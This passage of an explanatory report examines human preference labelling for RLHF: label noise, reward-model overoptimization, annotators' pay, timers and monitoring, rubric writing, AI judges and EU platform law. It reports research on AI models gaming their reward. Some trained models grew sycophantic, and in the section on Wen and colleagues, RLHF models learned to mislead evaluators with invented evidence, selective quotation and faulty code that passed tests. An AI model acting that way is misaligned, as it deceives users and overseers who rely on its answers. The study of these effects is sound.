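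To see how often real reward models have this tilt, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling. Choosing from more responses made the results more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

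So the same procedure can make a model more truthful when the labels favor truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy grew during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2 and others didn't. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so preference labels can't be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that an annotator who writes a prompt and then judges the answers may reward those that contain her own misconception, which a different annotator might not share. They expect that giving the two jobs to different people would reduce sycophancy, but they haven't tested this.

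Amplification also makes individual biases hard to remove. Reward models often rely on several superficial features that occur together, such as length and a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that penalising one of them can redirect training towards the others.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Training can go wrong even if every label is right, because a reward model is only an approximation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without human annotators. They treated one large reward model as the truth, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers without random error, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they selected answers more strongly by a smaller model's scores, the large model's score for those answers rose at first and then fell.

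For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d(a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write, while a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d reaches a/(2b). Beyond that point, selection increasingly favours answers that score well because of the small model's mistakes. Larger reward models and more labels delayed or softened the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

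*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the greatest improvement achievable from preference labels grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 therefore raises it by only about 12%. The rule also holds for noisy labels, provided their errors are independent, but shared guidelines and timers may break that condition.

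In both studies, the model that supplies the labels also defines what a good answer is. When human labels are meant as evidence of what a good answer is, the annotators don't define it. If they favour length or flattery, extra labels can still raise scores on the developer's own measure, because that measure is based on the same kind of label.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the consequences on people. They trained small language models for two tasks, writing computer programs and picking and defending one of two answers to a question about a long passage. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge work the models produced before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers ten minutes per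 program, and both earned more for judging correctly.

RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but people approved the models' work more often. The last two columns of the table cover cases that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before | Wrong work approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
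| Reading; Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. They invented more plausible evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests people wrote. People hadn't put less effort into checking, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

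Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so these results don't prove that time pressure corrupts training. In the first row of the table, the reward model learned from people with no time limit, and the resulting language model still misled its readers. The limit applied only when people judged the finished models, and more time might or might not have helped them catch the errors.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less. The damage therefore came from the gap between what the reward measured and what was true. Hurried labelling can widen that gap, but the experiment shows that the gap can exist without hurry. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

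### How much noise can training tolerate?

Random label errors do fairly little harm in training. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that randomly flipping 10–20% of labels slightly improved one new type of reward model, perhaps because it kept the model from settling on superficial patterns. Flipping half of the labels inevitably reduced a standard Bradley-Terry model to chance, because such labels favour neither answer.

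*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder decline. A reward model's benchmark score fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, and to 0.757 when half were replaced. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so replacing half of the labels is closer to flipping a quarter of them. Noise percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

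Accuracy scores may understate the damage from distorted labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's data with increasing shares of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by less than one percentage point, which few developers would notice. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so it can hold steady while the reward model's confidence falls sharply.

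The effect also depended on which labels Wu swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. Annotators are presumably most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, especially if they have little time.

Wu also found that random errors can have a systematic effect. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped. A reward model that learns little from its labels may therefore give longer answers higher scores, even if the annotators made no consistent mistake.

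Some training methods correct for random flips explicitly. One, called robust DPO, adjusts direct preference optimisation for a known flip rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula, in which L is the ordinary training penalty for a pair and L′ is the penalty with the labels reversed:

corrected penalty = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

The same idea recovers the true preference in the bread example. With 20% of labels flipped, the short answer's share was 65%, and (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) gives the original 75%. But if the short answer's share is 45% because two in five annotators choose by length, a developer who assumes 20% random flips will adjust the figure to about 42%, which is further from the true 75%.

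*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared randomly flipped labels with flips that depended on the length of the answers. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, a method designed to withstand noise did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation. Performance declined more gradually with the paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily disturbed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) had some success with a method that uses features such as length to learn which pairs are likely to have flipped labels. The researchers in these experiments knew what kind of errors to look for because they had introduced them, whereas a vendor's client usually doesn't know.

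Buying more labels is no substitute for checking them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data and got no improvement over the model they started with, whereas pairs that had passed their checks did help. Most of the extra labels probably came from machines, so this isn't direct evidence about hurried annotators.

### Working conditions or ordinary bias?

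Most of this research shows that annotators' judgements contain shared errors, or that shared errors do harm in training. Hardly any of it connects the errors to guidelines, timers or pay. The obvious alternative explanation is that people like confident, detailed and agreeable answers whatever their working conditions.

Several of the results support that explanation. The crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* passed more than 97% of their attention checks and still trusted assertive answers too much. Chatbot Arena's voters follow no vendor's guidelines and have no quota, yet they favoured agreeable answers almost as much as Anthropic's annotators did. Wen and colleagues trained their models on judgements made without a time limit, and the models still learned to mislead.

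People may not have a settled preference to begin with. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare chatbot answers and then explain their choices. Four times each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not object to 91% of these swaps, and some confidently justified the answer they had rejected. Requiring a written reason, as NVIDIA did, may therefore make annotators think harder without proving that the reason led to the choice. However, 40% of the participants showed some sign of awareness, so a few may have noticed the swap but decided not to complain to the person paying them.

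Working conditions may still have an effect. The crowdworkers who trusted assertive answers all had a 100% approval rating on earlier tasks, so the researchers had selected people who were good at satisfying clients. Chatbot Arena's voters have no timer, but they also have little reason to spend ten minutes checking facts.

Working conditions could also strengthen a bias they didn't create. Suppose that 25% of annotators would choose the longer answer about bread under any conditions. The short answer would still win with 56% of the votes. If a tight deadline led another 15% to choose the longer answer by default, the short answer's share would drop to 45% and the reward model would learn the wrong order. The deadline would have changed the result, even though most of these annotators would have chosen the longer answer without it.

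Testing whether this happens would require data that companies don't release. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets contain the prompts, the answers and the choices, often the time of each judgement, and sometimes a code for the annotator. They usually leave out annotators' workload, breaks and previous tasks. Outside researchers can therefore find a bias towards long answers in the labels, but can't check whether it was stronger among the annotators who had the least time.

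## Does giving annotators more discretion produce better labels?

AI companies increasingly buy judgements from people with specialist knowledge. When chatbots were weak, almost anyone could tell which of two answers was better. Dzieza and Field (2025) explain in *Feeding the machine* that the work became harder as chatbots improved. Judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training. But hiring experts doesn't necessarily give them more discretion. Projects that recruit them also tend to change the pay, the time allowed and the instructions, so any improvement in the labels is hard to attribute to discretion.

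### Experts who write the criteria

Many of these experts now write rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers to a particular prompt, instead of comparing answers. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a March 2026 report on this work in The Verge and *New York Magazine*. Many had worked for Mercor, a marketplace that says about 30,000 professionals use it each week. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal, and each task took several hours. Workers at other stages checked rubrics or used them to grade chatbots' answers.

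According to Dzieza, companies turned to rubrics because training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, since a computer can run code and check whether it works. There is no such test for advertising copy or financial analysis, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics for them.

For the question about stale bread, a food scientist might award three points for explaining that the starch recrystallises and two for advice on storage, and deduct four for claiming that bread goes stale only because it dries out. A short answer that covers only the starch scores 3. A longer one that covers the starch and storage but makes the false claim scores 1 (3 + 2 − 4). By choosing the criteria and the points, she decides what counts as a good answer, which in Braverman's terms is conception. In jobRxiv's *Mathematics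 Domain Expert*, Mercor advertises for senior mathematicians to do the same in their field by writing the reference solutions and proofs that "define what 'correct' looks like".

The food scientist's authority is narrow, though. The client decides which kinds of prompt it needs, a reviewer can reject her rubric, and she has no control over the rubric after she submits it. Suppose she spends two hours writing it and the company pays her $55 an hour. That rate is the middle of the range in Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advertisement for people to write research questions and evaluation materials. If an AI model then uses the $110 rubric to grade 100,000 answers, her judgement has cost about a tenth of a cent per answer.

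Taylor spent twenty-six years on tests before he could put his machinists' knowledge on a slide rule, whereas rubric writers write down the rules themselves. One linguist told Dzieza he had a year of steady rubric work on a project that needed questions the model could not yet answer. Late in 2025 his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, because the model kept finding the right papers. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when Dzieza wrote about him. It isn't clear how much his rubrics had contributed to the model's improvement.

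The linguist keeps his knowledge after selling it for a single fee, as a consultant does, but a consultant can also cite one job to win the next. Mercor's workers sign agreements that forbid them from describing their projects beyond generalities, and managers refer to the customer only as "the client". Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that raters who can't prove what they've done can't demand what they're worth. Rubric writing therefore returns conception to workers for only a few hours, and the company owns it afterward.

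### Freedom over the answer, control over the clock

Mercor's advertisement for generalists offers work on one's own schedule, without the high pressure of a typical internship. Many of the people Dzieza interviewed had a different experience. Chris, who used to draft television episodes, had his time tracked to the second by a program called Insightful. Mercor could dock his pay for time the program classed as unproductive, and if he stopped typing for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. He sometimes saw colleagues admit in the group chat that they had gone over the target time on a tricky task, and the next day they were gone. He began switching the program off while he read instructions, and he worked unpaid when he ran over the target.

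Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that projects became more demanding as they went on, while the time allowed and the pay fell. One retail expert's job was to find requests that would defeat a chatbot. After her target dropped from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, she turned off Insightful, the monitoring software, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to do it. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human, so a client paying for human expertise received work done partly by chatbots.

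Data companies say they need this monitoring software to count hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. Their worry about AI is justified, since the retail expert did use it, but monitoring didn't stop her, and a shorter deadline gave her a reason to start. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. Her response addresses complaints about cancelled projects better than complaints about deductions. Dzieza's interviewees weren't a random sample, and some did well, including a playwright who earned $10,000 a month.

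Under what Friedman calls responsible autonomy, employers give workers some freedom in exchange for their commitment. Mercor's experts had freedom over what they wrote, but the target times and monitoring were direct control, and the company offered them no lasting job to commit to. Chris said workers who asked for guidance might get a picture of a corgi with the words "Use your judgment", although anyone who judged wrongly could lose the work. This gives workers some discretion, but it also shifts the risk of unclear instructions onto them, so they have good reason to guess what the client wants.

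Friedman expected employers to offer autonomy to people they could not easily replace, but a degree doesn't guarantee that someone is hard to replace. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, on 4 December 2026 Surge AI was advertising work in law, medicine and finance to US residents at $300 an hour, while Volga Partners was offering $24. The category covers many different jobs, so some of that gap reflects differences in the work rather than in workers' bargaining power.

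### Expertise, discussion and tools

HelpSteer3-Preference allows a rough comparison between experts and other annotators. Scale AI required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions and work experience in software engineering for code, while Translated required fluency in the language. After filtering, agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the multilingual set. Annotators on general questions, who had to meet less strict requirements, reached 0.896. Expertise did not visibly affect agreement, but filtering out outlying scores and contested pairs would have hidden most differences. The experts' labels may still have been more accurate.

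These specialists had little discretion. NVIDIA's guidelines, which Wang and colleagues published in full, rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Annotators had to match the strength of each preference to the gap between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. If the answers seemed tied, they were supposed to slightly prefer the shorter one. They also had to open their written explanations with a set phrase, such as "The response is mostly helpful".

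At least one of these rules may have affected the labels more than the annotators' expertise did. NVIDIA asked the software engineers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on their labels picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a test of judging ability. A reward model trained only on the science labels did so in 66.7%. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so the gap amounts to five pairs. Still, Wang and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style explains the weak result, because the test counts only correctness. The engineers' labels may be good for a developer who wants readable code.

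The two vendors' annotators also used the scale differently. Scale AI's tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more similar answers.

Both vendors describe fairly good working terms. Scale AI has 24-hour support, moderated discussion channels and an anonymous hotline. Translated pays active annotators at least their local minimum wage, limits sign-ups so that they spend less unpaid time looking for work, and lets them appeal bad ratings. Wang and colleagues don't compare these terms with worse ones or give figures for complaints and appeals, so the effect of these terms on the labels is unknown.

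In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) gave annotators more say over the concepts they were labelling. They hired seven people through a US staffing agency to label 11,973 online comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. The researchers used the annotators' feedback during training to help rewrite the definitions, and one researcher then met the annotators every week to discuss hard cases. The annotators' agreement on five of the qualities averaged about 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.27 in an earlier dataset of similar size that crowdworkers had labelled without discussion.

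The discussions can't explain all of the agreement among the seven annotators, who had also passed an interview, earned $15 to $18 an hour and attended three training sessions. Clearer definitions probably helped too. In two pilot studies with crowdworkers, who held no discussions, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 before the researchers refined the definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 afterwards. The seven annotators may also have been unusually similar, since none described themselves as politically centrist or right of centre, which could easily affect what they saw as moral outrage. They also had little control over their pace, because they had to label at least 30 comments an hour, and later 40 in one of the two groups.

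Skywork-Reward-V2 comes closer to separating these influences, because Liu and colleagues kept the same annotators but changed what they had to work with. The annotators checked three similar sets of existing preference pairs. The researchers then trained reward models on the results, starting from one that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
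|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus an AI-written description of the task and guideline for that pair | 1.1 points |
| All of this, plus a detailed protocol, a search engine and AI assistants | 3.2 points |

In one sense, annotators had the most discretion in the first condition, because nobody told them what to look for, yet their labels helped least. The increase from 0.4 to 1.1 could be mostly chance, since the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, but the increase to 3.2 is too large to explain that way.

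The last condition combined stricter rules with better tools. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. Many of the benchmark questions have a correct answer, so looking things up was bound to help. The result is good evidence for equipping annotators well, but it is weaker evidence about questions of taste and doesn't isolate the effect of discretion. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to keep the people, pay, time and tools the same and tell only half of the annotators that they could depart from the guideline if they had a good reason.

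### What human labels are for in 2026

Developers now have several ways to score a model's answers, and all of them depend on human judgement somewhere.

| Source of the score | How it works | Where people decide what is good |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels | A reward model learns from annotators' choices | In the guidelines and in each choice |
| AI feedback | A language model picks the better answer | In its instructions, examples and earlier training |
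| Rubrics | A person or an AI model grades answers against written criteria | In the criteria and their points |
| Automatic checks | A program tests the answer, for instance by running code | In the choice of test |

Automatic checks have taken over where someone can specify a test, as in mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can specify a test for an engaging story, and that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. Demand has continued, with AITraining.jobs counting 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026, though these cover many kinds of work besides comparing answers. The leading developers don't disclose how much of their training still relies on people's choices between answers.

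A small number of human labels can guide a much larger number of machine labels. At Skywork, people first checked a limited set of pairs. AI models then labelled others, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, found the pairs it got wrong and looked for more like them. After eight rounds, they filtered tens of millions of further pairs without human involvement and ended up with 26 million.

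Liu and colleagues tested one round of this process. The reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points when AI models filtered the new pairs on their own, and by 2.3 points when humans checked them. Giving the AI models human-checked examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. The researchers suggest their AI judges may not have been good enough. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap between AI and human checking may well have closed on questions with a correct answer. But even a very capable model needs some evidence from users to know what they prefer.

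If developers use human labels this way, each label has more influence than before. For example, if a guideline leads annotators to favour long answers in the pairs they check, the AI models that learn from those examples may favour long answers in millions of pairs that no person reads.

### Does an AI judge escape the problem?

Timers and penalties can't distort an AI judge's choices as they might distort a person's, but the judge still works from somebody's instructions. If the food scientist's rubric didn't deduct points for false claims, an AI judge using it would give undeserved credit to every answer that contained them. A human annotator might notice the gap and complain, as a contractor did about the Gemini skipping rule, so AI judges can separate conception from execution more completely than Taylor did.

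The separation isn't total, because a criterion such as "explains the process clearly" still needs interpreting. An AI judge's interpretation comes from its training, which may have included earlier, distorted preference labels. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which supplied the labels for some early datasets, also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Liu and colleagues tried to limit such problems by combining verdicts from several models and randomising the order of the two answers. This should cancel out biases specific to one model, but not those that all the models share.

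A mistake in the instructions matters more when they are applied at scale. If a rubric leads to the wrong label on 5% of pairs and an AI judge applies it faithfully to 26 million pairs, 1.3 million labels will be wrong, concentrated in the same kinds of pair. Running the judge again would produce nearly identical labels, so the high agreement between runs would not reveal the errors.

A company can correct an AI judge far more easily than a human workforce. Once someone notices that the rubric is missing a criterion, the company can add it and regrade every answer, whereas with human annotators it would have to buy the labels again. It can also change one line of the rubric and count how many verdicts change, to see how many labels that line decided. The best way to find mistakes in the rubric is to have people judge a sample of answers without it, which is a good reason to keep paying some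 human annotators and to give them real discretion.

### Which changes are worth their cost?

Letting annotators skip what they can't judge is probably the simplest improvement. NVIDIA told annotators outside the coding group to flag any pair that required coding ability. Google later set the opposite rule for Gemini. But NVIDIA's rule didn't cover most other gaps in knowledge, so someone who knew nothing about medieval history still had to choose between two answers about it.

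Suppose an annotator understands 70 pairs out of 100 and gets 85% of those right, but has to guess on the other 30. She will label about 74.5 pairs correctly (59.5 + 15). If she can pass the 30 hard ones to a specialist who is also right 85% of the time, the total rises to 85. If each of her labels costs $3 and each of the specialist's costs $10, the 100 labels will cost $510 instead of $300. The company should also pay her for the time she spent reading the pairs she skipped, or she will have a reason to guess.

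An "equally good" option solves a different problem, since an annotator can understand both answers and have no preference. Three such annotators following NVIDIA's rule for ties would all choose the shorter answer, and the pair would enter the training data as a slight preference that none of them had. The rule also did not prevent a bias towards longer answers. In one test, the reward model trained on the English labels ranked a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. Adding the option has almost no downside, except that some annotators might use it to avoid thinking.

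In the earlier experiment on web pages, asking for written reasons made labels more reliable and took experienced workers almost no extra time. NVIDIA asked annotators to write much more, with 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer and another 10 to 50 on the choice between them. Typing this at 40 words a minute would take about 3 to 14 minutes per pair. A sentence or two may be enough for a reviewer to tell a considered disagreement from a careless one, even though Wu's experiment suggests that people can't always explain what decided their choice.

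Hourly pay protects careful work only if the annotator doesn't also have to meet a strict time target. Suppose the retail expert earned $50 an hour. When her target fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, her maximum pay per task would have fallen from $400 to $175. If a task still took her eight hours, she would have made about $22 an hour. A company that drops these targets has to pay for slow workers, but it could limit that cost by checking each annotator's average speed over several weeks, which would still let them spend longer on a hard pair. No experiment has yet shown that hourly pay improves preference labels.

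Appeals take little of reviewers' time. If reviewers reject 5% of 10,000 labels and annotators contest a fifth of those rejections, a senior reviewer has 100 appeals to read, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Appeals help most when a successful one also corrects the reference item, because a wrong answer key otherwise penalises every annotator who gets that item right. But appeals can only work if annotators believe they won't be removed for complaining.

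Discussing hard cases is more expensive. In Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' study, each annotator trained for seven hours before producing a usable label, and a skilled researcher had to work with them for weeks afterwards. The researchers call the method time-intensive and costly. They also found that annotators were still discovering new problems with the definitions weeks into the work, which a one-off training session would have missed. The main danger is that one persuasive person changes everyone's mind. A company can guard against this by having people label alone first, keeping those labels, and using the discussion to improve the guidelines. If a developer wants to measure differences in taste, discussion may remove them.

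Publishing annotators' working conditions along with a dataset would let other researchers find out which conditions produce better labels, though it wouldn't directly improve the labels in that dataset. HelpSteer3-Preference already includes its guidelines, vendors' names and a breakdown of annotators by country. Developers could add the median time per pair, the basis of pay, and the rates of skipping, rejection and appeal. Vendors that track activity to the second must already have most of these figures. The main drawback is that a vendor whose labels came from three-minute timers would find them harder to sell.

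European law now covers some of these practices but barely regulates task design. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. It applies to work done in the EU, including entirely online work, through platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. When an automated system contributes to such a decision, or to a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. These protections also cover self-employed workers. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes they are an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms may not use automated monitoring in ways that put undue pressure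 on employees, which might rule out some timers. But the directive doesn't require a skip option, a minimum time per pair or guidelines that make sense, and it doesn't protect an annotator working in Nairobi, even if their labels train a model for European users.
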